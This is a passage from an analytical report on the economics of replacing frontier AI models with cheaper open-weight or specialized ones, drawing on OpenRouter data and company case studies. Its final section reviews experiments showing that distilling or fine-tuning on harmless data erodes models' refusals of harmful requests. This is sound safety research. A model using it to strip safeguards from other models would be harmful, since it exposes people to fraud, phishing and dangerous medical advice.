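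Aubakirova and colleagues also warn that small models are the ones people most often run on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't count them. Total use of small models may therefore have grown even as their share on the platform fell. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post from Mozilla's AI subsidiary, makes this its main criticism and argues that small models probably do a lot of on-device translation, summarization and local data processing. The criticism is fair, but the post also promotes a Mozilla.ai product for tracking local usage. It offers no count of its own, so the size of this largely unmonitored market remains unknown.

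Cost isn't the only reason people choose open-weight models. More than half of the tokens these models processed on OpenRouter went to roleplay (interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters), followed by programming at 15 to 20%. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute roleplay's share partly to open models having fewer content filters. Some of the demand for open models therefore comes from people who want looser limits, and it would probably persist even if closed models cost the same.

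### Paying six times as much

Nagle and Yue studied the same marketplace, OpenRouter, from May to September 2025 and asked why customers still bought closed models. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue, at roughly six times the price of open ones. In one September week, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million and DeepSeek's brought in $76,000. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance on a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2025, they took 13 weeks on average to match a new closed leader on that test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

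To estimate how much buyers could have saved, Nagle and Yue searched each week for closed models that had a cheaper open rival with a higher benchmark score. They then calculated the bill if every customer of those closed models had switched. In their middle estimate, spending fell by 70.6%. They applied that percentage to the whole market for renting models by the token, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025:

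0.706 × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion

Both numbers on the left are uncertain. Nagle and Yue estimated the market by projecting forward from a survey of the first half of the year, assuming exponential growth. Two other ways of sizing the market, combined with different rules for choosing the replacement model, give savings as high as $48.3 billion. The 70.6% figure depends on the assumptions that benchmark scores capture everything a customer needs and that switching is free. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, that companies build whole systems around a closed model and that moving away is expensive in the short run. Security, regulation and reliability can also be good reasons to stay.

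Even fewer buyers may build their own models, since so many passed over a ready-made one that was better on paper and much cheaper. This isn't certain, because a company that builds its own model has little need for OpenRouter, and Nagle and Yue deliberately excluded fine-tuned models and adapters from their study.

Nagle and Yue also ran the reverse calculation, which has received less attention. If open models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, total spending would rise by only 1.0 to 3.5%. The increase is small partly because open models had a small share of the market and partly because vendors already sold cheap closed models of similar quality, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series. Nagle and Yue add that some customers of expensive closed models could have saved money by switching to these instead of to open models. They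 presume that such models are distilled from larger ones. If so, a company that wanted a cheap distilled model in 2025 could already rent one from a frontier lab.

### Open-weight models take the lead in 2026

Open-weight models overtook closed models in OpenRouter's traffic in the spring of 2026. In a post dated June 2, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) calculated that open-weight models had reached 69.1% of tokens in the latest week. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, a daily compilation of OpenRouter's data by the makers of a software tool, shows a smaller swing, from 60 to 40 in favor of closed models in March to the reverse by mid-June.

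| Period | Open-weight share of OpenRouter tokens | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | about 21% on average | Nagle and Yue |
| August 2025 | 45% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | about 33% | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| December 2025 | 25% | Demirer and colleagues |
| March 2026 | 40% | Dirac |
| Early June 2026 | 69% | Tunguz |
| Mid-June 2026 | 60% | Dirac |

The 2025 rows describe the same platform but don't agree very well. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the open share stayed below 30%, which conflicts with their own figure for August. Counting rules explain some of the differences in the table. Dirac covers only the ten largest labs and classifies each lab as open or closed, while Tunguz classifies individual models. Promotions also distort the numbers, because a model that is free for two weeks can attract enormous traffic. The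 exact percentages aren't reliable, but the increase during 2026 is too large for counting rules to explain.

OpenRouter's model rankings show the same pattern. Shrivastava reports that the five models that processed the most tokens in June 2026 were all open-weight, led by DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to NeuronFeed's summary of Mozilla's updated figures, the top seven were all open-weight in July.

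Closed models did much better by other measures. They still led in the number of requests in June, with Google handling 28.7% and Anthropic and OpenAI together about 20%. Token counts give extra weight to coding agents, which read large amounts of code. A programming request on OpenRouter often exceeds 20,000 input tokens, the equivalent of ten of the support tickets in the earlier example. In Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), an April snapshot, Claude Opus 4.6 came first in spending among the apps that Codesota tracked, at $25 million a month, but only about fourth in tokens. Anthropic's share of all tokens had fallen from about 25% to 12% in a year.

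Mozilla combines two of these measures when it claims, in announcing the report, that open models do about a third of real-world AI work for 4% of the revenue. The 4% appears to predate the 2026 surge. Shrivastava dates it to May to September 2025, the period Nagle and Yue studied, when open models' share of tokens was about a fifth. Mozilla's savings estimate of $24.8 billion is also identical to theirs, so it doesn't add independent support.

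### The September price war

Closed vendors responded with price cuts. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in the same week of September 2026. OpenAI said GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna halved costs for its top business customers compared with the previous versions, and Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that xAI had promoted Grok 4.7 on price a day earlier and lost much of its advantage within 24 hours. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, also new that month, had climbed to first place on OpenRouter. Anthropic's tenfold cut to the price of Haiku was part of the same price competition.

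Cheap closed models had been popular well before this. In an undated snapshot of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, apparently from early 2026, five of the ten most used models were fast, cheap ones from Google and xAI. They processed 47% of the top ten's tokens, compared with 26% for the three open-weight models on the list. Customers can benefit from this competition without any retraining, because they can switch models by changing a name in their software.

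More companies would have to monitor cheap open-weight models than cheap proprietary ones. Only Google hosts Gemini Flash. For open-weight models, Demirer and colleagues counted 90 hosting companies on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 early in the year, and 14 of the models had at least ten hosts each. If one host blocks a customer for misuse, the customer could move to another and keep using the same model.

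### Do lower prices create more work for models?

Cheap models can gain share without expensive ones losing work if low prices create enough new demand. Economists measure this effect with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. If it is above one, total spending rises as prices fall. This is the condition for the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use increases the total amount consumed.

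Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of 1.11, so halving the price multiplies usage by 2^1.11, or about 2.16, and increases spending by 8%. They compared companies hosting the same open-weight model and measured how much a host's traffic grew relative to its rivals' when it cut its price. Because the model was the same, differences in quality between models couldn't distort the result.

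Much of that extra traffic presumably came from the rivals, so it didn't add to total demand. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller than 1.11, and conclude that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't hold in the short run. OpenRouter's software also favors cheaper hosts by default, so some of the response doesn't reflect customers' decisions. The 1.11 estimate is imprecise too, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% range from about 0.7 to 1.5.

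Aubakirova and colleagues found that usage barely responded to price. Across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about 0.05 to 0.07. But this compares expensive models that people like with cheap ones that may not be very good, so differences in quality hide much of the effect of price. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues' estimate fell by half, to 0.55, when they didn't adjust for differences between models.

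Financial firms reached the opposite conclusion in 2026. According to Mills, Citadel Securities found that falling token prices were increasing both usage and total spending on AI, and Morgan Stanley expects cheap Chinese models to raise overall demand for computing. OpenRouter's growth offers only weak support for this conclusion. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that between March and July OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled while its revenue per token fell by about 60%. That would imply an elasticity of about 1.2 if only price had changed, but better models and new customers arrived in the same months. The estimates also don't quite fit together, because three times the tokens at 40% of the revenue per token would increase revenue by only a fifth over the whole period, far less than the 29% a month in the title.

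Both sides may be right, because they are describing different timescales. A company won't automate a department because a host cut its prices this week, but it might after several years of falling prices. Demirer and colleagues allow for this and point to the enormous growth in token use across the industry.

Usage changes after individual releases are perhaps more useful here than any single elasticity. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, grew without visibly taking traffic from other popular models. Similarly, Dirac's data shows that closed models' token counts kept rising in 2026 while their share fell. Much of the work cheap models do seems to be new, so frontier models can lose share without a drop in usage.

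### Cheaper, smaller or specialized?

The evidence for a move to cheaper models is fairly strong from spring 2026 on, at least on OpenRouter and when measured in tokens. The move is much weaker when measured in dollars. The average price was flat in 2025 but probably didn't stay flat, if Asplund's estimate of revenue per token is even roughly right.

There is little sign that buyers are moving to models small enough for a company to run easily itself. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the leader in June, is large by the size classes in *State of AI* and would be small only if measured by its active parameters. Kimi K3 needs at least eight machines with eight GPUs each, according to NeuronFeed. Buyers seem to be choosing models that are cheap for a large host to run, which is roughly what one would expect given the cost of idle chips.

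Specialized models show up clearly in one field, programming, which grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. Qwen2.5 Coder and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 both sold well there, and Demirer and colleagues attribute much of the fall in the open-weight share in late 2025 to xAI's coding model. But AI developers made these models for a huge shared market, so they are not evidence that ordinary companies are training models for their own jobs.

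The market data is close to useless on that narrower question. Demirer and colleagues cover only models that customers rent by the token, and Nagle and Yue excluded fine-tuned models. If a company replaced a rented model with a private one, its tokens would disappear from these records, just as they would if it had switched vendors or cancelled the project. SlashData's published results divide models into open and closed, and give no figure for models that firms have fine-tuned or built themselves.

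SlashData found that 51% of developers who use open models run them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers using open models complain most about deployment, scaling and maintenance, while model performance is among their least common complaints. The production rate for closed models rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, but for open models it rises only from 53% to 57%. A bigger budget therefore doesn't seem to solve the problem. This is indirect evidence about private fine-tuned models, but a company with one usually has all of these difficulties too. Shrivastava reports a similar gap from Mozilla's study, in which AI projects reached production 67% of the time with an established vendor's help and 33% when companies built everything themselves.

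## Company reports and task trials: what replaced the frontier model

Most public evidence on companies replacing frontier models comes from company announcements, interviews and news reports, because companies that build their own models drop out of the market data.

### Harvey: specialized but not small

The gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June. That means its direct costs of serving customers rose from about 50 cents per dollar of revenue to $1.50. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the fall to the cost of rented models and takes the figures from Bloomberg, which cited an unnamed source. Customers began using Harvey's AI agents far more after the company updated them in March, and Harvey says its token usage has risen twentyfold this year.

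Most of the cost of running an agent comes from input, because at every step the agent sends the model its instructions, its tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the latest tool result. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites an estimate that input makes up about 85% of the cost of an agent session. It also cites a study of eight frontier models in which an average coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as one turn of a coding chat. *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, puts Harvey's usage at 13 trillion tokens a month. At $1 per million tokens, roughly what OpenRouter's customers paid for input in 2025, that would cost $13 million a month.

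In August, Harvey released Tenet, its own legal model, which it made by further training Kimi K3. Tenet is specialized but not small, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Harvey used reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, each with a short request from a partner, a client's documents and tools for searching them. A second model, Kimi 2.6, graded the finished work against an expert's checklist, which had 50 items on average. Because Tenet learned from those grades rather than from a teacher model's outputs, it isn't mainly a distilled model.

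Training used about 150 GPUs for two months, or roughly 219,000 GPU-hours. At $5 per GPU-hour, that costs $1.1 million, not counting the lawyers and other experts who wrote and corrected the training data. This is far more than the $60,000 for the ticket sorter in the earlier example, but a company that spends millions a month on models could recover it quickly.

On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), a model passes a task only if it meets every item on the checklist. Fireworks AI, which supplied the training platform, reports in *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* that Tenet passed 19.7% of tasks and the original Kimi K3 passed 10.8%. Tenet cost $5.92 per task and Kimi K3 cost $5.62, so the cost per passed task fell from about $52 to $30. But Harvey ran Tenet's test itself and took Kimi K3's score from Vals, an outside tester that runs the benchmark on its own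 software, which makes the improvement difficult to interpret.

Such differences can change scores substantially. According to Moonshot's Kimi site, another tester, Artificial Analysis, gave the original Kimi K3 26.7% on the same benchmark, which is higher than Tenet's score in Harvey's test. On a separate set of corporate law tasks, Fireworks AI reports an improvement from 58.8% to 74.0%. Harvey's appendix shows that the original Kimi K3 reaches 67.5% when it runs in Harvey's harness, the software that gives a model its files and tools. So 8.7 of the 15.2 percentage points came from the harness and required no training.

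Harvey's margin turned positive again after Tenet's release "and other changes to how it uses AI", according to Constantin. It is unclear how much Tenet contributed. Harvey called it a research preview, and its announcement lists moving the work into production as a next step. Bloomberg's story appeared only a month later. Anthropic told investors in a slide that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic has an interest in making that point, but even if it is true, Harvey could save a lot by using the expensive model for only a minority of requests.

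Harvey had motives besides cost. OpenAI is one of its investors, but 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI had hired the founder of a contract software company to run its own legal business, and that Anthropic had released a document review tool for lawyers. A company in this situation might want its own model even if renting one were cheaper, because owning one improves its bargaining position.

Harvey scrapped an earlier custom legal model after general reasoning models overtook it, according to Sacra's *Harvey shifts to workflow orchestration*. In May 2025, Harvey (2025) reported that seven general models beat its original system on its own legal benchmark, less than a year after it had published the first results. Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* described the new plan as tuning other vendors' models instead of building its own. Harvey reversed that plan fifteen months later. Tenet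 could also become obsolete, although Harvey can now repeat the training on a newer open-weight model.

Harvey's announcement also describes less publicized models that are closer to cheap specialists than Tenet is. With a partner, Harvey trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to remember a law firm's past cases, partly by distilling data the model generated itself. Harvey says the result is competitive with leading frontier models at a 90% lower cost per query. Another model, which extracts data from large sets of documents, costs about a tenth as much per answer as the strongest models in Harvey's comparison and cites its evidence more accurately. Harvey plans to add these abilities to its product over time, and it also wants law firms to build their own models. According to 凤凰网, Harvey's customers include 1,300 organizations. If each trained a model on its own files, evaluators would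 have 1,300 sets of weights to test.

### Intercom: one small model and one large one

Fin, Intercom's customer service agent, summarizes the customer's problem from their messages before it searches for an answer. Intercom replaced GPT-4.1 with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model for this step. The change saved almost the entire cost, according to Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, in Bronsdon (2026), *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*. Reid said he didn't remember the exact amount, but that it could have been about $250,000 a month.

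Intercom also published its test results, including the failures. It trained several models on 60,000 anonymized samples and replayed real customer requests through them. The main measure was the answer rate, which Fin's research post defines as the share of requests for which the agent could provide an answer. The post gives these results:

| Model writing the summary | Similarity score | Answer rate |
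|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | reference | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | 0.938 | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0.900 | 55.0% |
| Gemma, 8 billion | 0.850 | 51.0% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion, trained only on confirmed successes | 0.930 | 36.4% |

The 8-billion-parameter models weren't good enough, even on a narrow task with plenty of data. More worryingly, the version in the last row cut the answer rate by more than 40%. Intercom had trained it only on conversations in which the customer confirmed that the answer solved the problem, a seemingly sensible way to select data. Yet its similarity score, which appears to measure how closely a summary matches GPT-4.1's, was almost as high as the successful model's. A company that checked only this score would have missed the failure. Using GPT-4.1 as the reference also suggests that Intercom trained the models to imitate it, which would make them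 distilled.

The size of the saving is harder to confirm. Fin's product page lists a cost reduction of only 12.5% for an "Issue Summarizer" compared with frontier models, which doesn't match Reid's account. The figure may describe a later version or be a percentage of a different total. The saving also depended on prices at the time. OpenAI's list price for GPT-4.1 was $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. With nine input tokens for every output token, $250,000 would buy about 96 billion tokens at those prices. The same tokens would cost about $13,500 on Haiku 5.5 today. If Haiku's summaries are good enough, a company with the same task could now get most of the saving by switching to that rented model.

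In 2026, Intercom went further and replaced the model that writes Fin's answers. *Announcing Fin Apex* says Intercom's own model, Apex, took over from Claude Sonnet 4.0 for nearly all English chats and emails. According to Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training*, Intercom reports that Apex resolves 73.1% of customer issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about a fifth of the cost of using frontier models directly. Apex is another large specialist, with hundreds of billions of parameters, according to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Intercom wouldn't tell VentureBeat which model Apex was built from, so outsiders can't check what it might have inherited.

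A two-point lead in resolution rate is small, and response speed can distort live comparisons. Reid says slower answers can raise the resolution rate, perhaps because customers think the bot has done more work. Apex is faster than its rivals, so this effect would probably work against it. Reid also says that most of Fin's improvement, from resolving 30% of issues to nearly 70%, came from the components around the main model, such as a custom model that ranks search results. In that period, Intercom's specialized models did more to improve a frontier model's answers than to replace it.

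### What other companies changed

Constantin reports that Decagon, another customer service company, handles 80% of queries with its own models, and that Abridge, which makes software for doctors, is building a clinical model on NVIDIA's open weights. Constantin gives no savings figure for either company. Decagon's saving could be well below 80%, because the remaining queries may be the expensive ones. If each of them costs three times as much as a routine query, they would have made up 43% of the original bill, and Decagon would save only 57% even if its own models were free to run.

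The financial company Revolut cut its coding costs by replacing Claude with models it hosts itself, according to Hale (2026), in *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*. Hosting the models privately also means Anthropic can no longer monitor the work. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that Lindy, a start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4 because it was ten times cheaper. DeepSeek-V4 is a general model, so this switch involved no specialization.

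Larger companies have also reported savings. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes Pinterest's chief executive as saying that open models further trained on Pinterest's data cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed models. Gergely presents this as a bill falling from $100 to $8, but the executive compared two options and didn't say what Pinterest used to pay. Gergely also puts AT&T's savings at 56% in a heading, but according to the quoted report, costs fell by "as much as 56%" for some advanced tasks, with a 2% drop in quality.

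Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, reduced its spending through routing and caching, without a new model. Caching, which lowers the price of repeated input, suits agents particularly well. If input makes up 85% of the bill at full price, three quarters of it repeats, and repeated input costs a tenth as much, caching alone cuts the bill by 57%.

| Company and use | Before | After | Kind of replacement | Reported saving |
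|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, legal work | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Tenet for some work | Specialized, very large, not mainly distilled | Margin positive again after several changes |
| Intercom, summaries | GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 | Small, specialized, probably distilled | Almost all of perhaps $250,000 a month |
| Intercom, answers | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | Apex | Specialized, large | About 80% |
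| Decagon, customer service | Rented models | Own models for 80% of queries | Company-built, size unknown | – |
| Abridge, clinical work | – | Model in development | Specialized | – |
| Pinterest, shopping assistant | – | Open models with further training | Specialized, size unknown | Over 92% per transaction, compared with closed models |
| Revolut, coding | Claude | Self-hosted models | Cheaper, specialization unknown | – |
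| Lindy, assistants | Other vendors' models | DeepSeek-V4 | Cheaper general model | About 90% |
| Uber, coding | Mostly frontier models | Open models for some tasks, plus many other changes | Cheaper general models | 34% per request, 52% per session |
| AT&T, various | Frontier models | Routing to open models | Cheaper general models | Up to 56% on some tasks |
| Coinbase, various | Frontier models | Routing and caching | No new model | – |

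Intercom's summarizer is the only clear case of a small specialized model replacing a frontier model. Specialized models can also take over central parts of a product, as Harvey's Tenet and Intercom's Apex have, but both are too large for most companies to host easily. The remaining savings came mainly from cheaper general models and better use of existing ones.

These causes are hard to separate in Uber's case. Within a few months, it moved some tasks to open-weight models, gave simpler jobs to cheaper models, reduced the default reasoning effort, shortened long inputs and cached prompts. Gergely thinks the open models saved the most. In Uber's figures, the most expensive open model costs $0.30 per code review, the cheapest frontier model $0.50 and the most expensive frontier model $2.50, so switching from an expensive frontier model to a cheap one achieves most of the possible saving. The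 Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a conference credited both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with controlling costs.

These companies are also a poor sample. A company that fine-tunes a model and abandons it has little reason to say so, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the published cases. Many of the people giving the advice have something to sell. Fireworks AI sells model training. Ramp is still deciding whether to train a model, but it already offers a router that it says cuts costs by 40% on average. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 4B helps Levro build a model training platform* reports that Levro, a small online bank, built an assistant on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and then started a business helping others do the same. In *Bigger AI models aren't always better* (Mills, 2026), an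 executive at Calix argues for specialized models, which his company makes for broadband networks, but he gives no cost figures.

### Trials on fixed tasks

A trial can avoid some of these problems by giving two models the same tasks. But independent trials of fine-tuned small models are still narrow. *Domain-Adapted Hybrid Mamba–Attention SLM for Legal Billing Review*, by Gattupalli, notes that most evidence comes from extracting a single field, such as a date. To test a complete job, Gattupalli trained an adapter for a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and used it on 531 legal billing records, covering nine kinds of task. A quarter of the training mix was general instruction data. The paper presents the model as a cost-effective alternative to frontier models.

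Banks are also interested in small models. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini describe a 12-billion-parameter model that answers banking questions from a bank's own documents. They used only 143 million tokens of training data and taught the model to cite its sources and to decline when it lacked a good answer. Training a model to decline for lack of information doesn't guarantee that it will refuse harmful requests.

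Changing the instructions can sometimes replace training. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, observes that the same prompt can make different models fail in different ways. He adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark, and in one of three budget settings he also sent difficult situations to a larger model. He measured success on tasks not used for tuning and counted the full inference cost. The 7% in the title excludes developer time. A company that spends $1,000 a month on a frontier model would save $930 a month, which pays for about nine hours of developer time at $100 an hour. The method also needs a reliable way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which is harder to do in a working bank than on a benchmark.

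Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark* reports a 22% improvement for GPT-5-mini from rewriting a prompt. The model originally succeeded in 55% of 40 simulated telecom support conversations. If the gain is relative, it amounts to about five more successes in 40, which could easily be chance. *Inference-Time Distillation*, a research paper, describes a system in which a large model first completes a small share of the tasks. For each remaining task, the system finds relevant examples of the large model's work and gives them to a cheaper model. Despite its name, the system doesn't train the cheaper model, so there are no new weights to evaluate.

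Routing trials have had mixed results. For its *Auto Routing Benchmark*, LiteLLM, whose router AT&T uses, ran three models on 300 chat, reasoning and coding prompts. A rule-based score of each prompt's complexity didn't predict when the cheapest model's answer would be acceptable. The mid-priced model cost 14.1 times as much as the cheapest one and did worse.

Chaos Labs' *Cortex Router · tau2-bench* (2026) tests a router that chooses one of three open-weight models for each customer service conversation. On 99 tasks, the router had a success rate of 81% at $0.159 per conversation. Using Kimi K3 for every task would have raised the success rate by six percentage points and cost about $0.41 per conversation. At that $0.25 difference, Kimi K3 is cheaper overall if a failed conversation costs the business more than about $4. The trial was small and retrospective, and the router sent about half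 of the tasks to Kimi K3. Given the router's low average cost, those tasks must have been considerably cheaper than Kimi K3's average, so the saving may not carry over to other traffic.

Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, offers a similar trade-off on a larger scale. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Suppose Opus costs $1 per task. If automatic tests catch every failure, a company can try Ergo first and send the 35% it fails to Opus, for an average of $0.45 per task. If nothing catches the failures, using Ergo alone saves $90 per 100 tasks but leaves 20 more tasks broken than Opus would. The saving disappears once a broken task costs more than $4.50 to find and fix, which is a few minutes of a programmer's time.

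## Laboratory experiments: whether refusals survive distillation

The company trials measured whether a cheaper model could do a job, not whether it would still refuse to help someone commit fraud or harm themselves. Developers train most chat models to refuse such requests, but a student that learns only from a teacher's useful answers may not keep that behavior. Researchers have tested this mainly on open-weight students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

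### How harmless training can remove refusals

Suppose a share h of the training examples are harmful requests answered with a refusal, and the rest are ordinary tasks. The average loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = (1 − h) · task loss + h · refusal loss

Support tickets and legal documents contain almost nothing that a model should refuse, so h is close to zero and the refusal loss has little effect on training. Training therefore doesn't stop the model from drifting toward compliance with harmful requests, though it doesn't push the model that way. Some drift is likely because the same weights produce both task answers and refusals.

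Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this effect for ordinary fine-tuning in 2023. A few harmful examples could remove an aligned model's refusals, and sometimes harmless data did too. According to a later explanation from Qi's group, cited in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026), alignment training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model usually continues as it began, so if it opens with "To do this" instead of "I can't", it is likely to help.

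A small shift in scores at the start can therefore change the whole answer. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time. By the softmax formula, the score for refusing is then ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9 higher than the score for complying. If training on thousands of direct, helpful answers raises the score for complying by 3, the model refuses only 49% of the time. The change would not show up on ordinary tasks, because the model hardly ever refused those before the training.

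A student that starts from an aligned chat model can lose its refusals during distillation. A student that starts from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, has few refusals to lose and may never acquire them. Published comparisons often mix up these two cases, even though only the first kind of student has an aligned original that a developer can use to repair it.

### Aligned students that lost refusals

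The cleanest test comes from *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026), which distilled three aligned student models on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. Each student's teacher was a larger aligned model from the same family, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training loss gave equal weight to matching the reference answers and matching the teacher's probabilities.

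They trained each student twice, once in its usual chat format, with special markers for the user's and assistant's turns, and once in plain text. They then tested all the students in the chat format. The table gives the share of harmful requests each student complied with on two refusal benchmarks.

| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
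| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

In the chat format, every student became less safe on both benchmarks, although neither the data nor the teacher was harmful. Distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, was not clearly safer than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Fine-tuned Gemma complied with 53.2% of SORRY-Bench requests and fine-tuned Qwen with 31.9% of HarmBench requests, both close to the rates for the distilled models. But distilled Llama complied with 39.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 22.5% for fine-tuned Llama.

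Training on plain text preserved more refusals but taught the students less. Both formats increased the overlap between the students' answers and the reference answers, but plain text produced only about half the chat format's gain for Llama and a sixth for Gemma. A company that compares the two formats on its own task would choose the chat format.

Training on plain text also seems to protect refusals less when the test prompts are in plain text. On SORRY-Bench prompts in that format, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0% of requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. Qwen's compliance rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. A vendor can force every request into the chat format, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

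Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models associate refusing with the markers of a conversation, and that training on thousands of harmless conversations weakens the association. They looked for evidence in each student's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After chat-format training, the direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.53 in Gemma and 0.54 in Qwen, where 1 means no change. After plain-text training, it was 0.99 in both. The measure doesn't explain everything, since Llama's refusal direction also barely changed after plain-text training, with a similarity of 0.97, while its HarmBench rate more than doubled.

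Some of these scores are probably noisy. When the researchers mixed the two formats half and half, Llama's HarmBench rate was 23.1%, lower than with either format alone. The average damage across the three families is therefore better evidence than any single score.

The largest aligned student in the published tests is DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, which started as Llama 3.3 70B. Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared it with its parent and its teacher in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), using GPT-4o to judge most of the answers. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely.

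| Test | Llama 3.3 (parent) | R1 (teacher) | R1-Distill 70B (student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and government safety rules | 52.9% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 7.4% | 22.3% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 49.6% | 43.2% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than its parent, Llama, on all four tests, though Llama already had almost no safety to lose on phishing. On two of the tests the student was also less safe than its teacher, R1, so its weaknesses were not all copied from R1. The student did not become more willing to answer questions in general. It fully answered 94.8% of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions, compared with 96.8% for Llama. The loss of safety varied by subject, and the student was 11 points safer than Llama on hateful and toxic content.

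Two reward models that score helpfulness also rated the student's harmful answers as more useful to the person asking. In the phishing test, an automated grader rated the student's social engineering at 1.96 out of 5 and Llama's at 1.61. Refusal counts don't measure this increase in skill.

### Students that never learned to refuse

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained an untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 25,000 harmless medical answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model they describe as aligned. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the trained student, its teacher Meditron-7B and the original base model. Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier, marked 86% of the student's answers as unsafe, compared with 66% of the teacher's and 46% of the base model's. On a larger set of 5,000 generated requests,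 the figures were 65%, 49% and 48%.

The student became more dangerous than its base model, although it never saw a harmful example. One plausible reason is that a base model often continues a question instead of answering it, while the student had learned to answer medical questions. The rate of unsafe answers also rose with more training, from 76% of the 50 requests for a student trained on 5,000 examples to 86% for one trained on 10,000.

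Jahan and Sun conclude that distillation transfers expertise but not safety. Their evidence that expertise transfers is weak. On harmless questions, the student's answers were less similar to Meditron's than the untuned base model's were by one measure (0.42 against 0.50), and only slightly more similar by another (0.35 against 0.32). Meditron is also a poor example of an aligned teacher if two thirds of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

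In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six R1-Distill models on a Chinese safety benchmark and compared each with an aligned "Instruct" model that they took to be its parent. But DeepSeek's model card for R1 lists an aligned parent only for the 70-billion-parameter student. The other five started from base models, so the comparison can't show what distillation removed from them, only how they differ from a related aligned model.

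| Distilled model | Risky content identified, aligned model → student | Harmful answers, aligned model → student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.5% → 54.4% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
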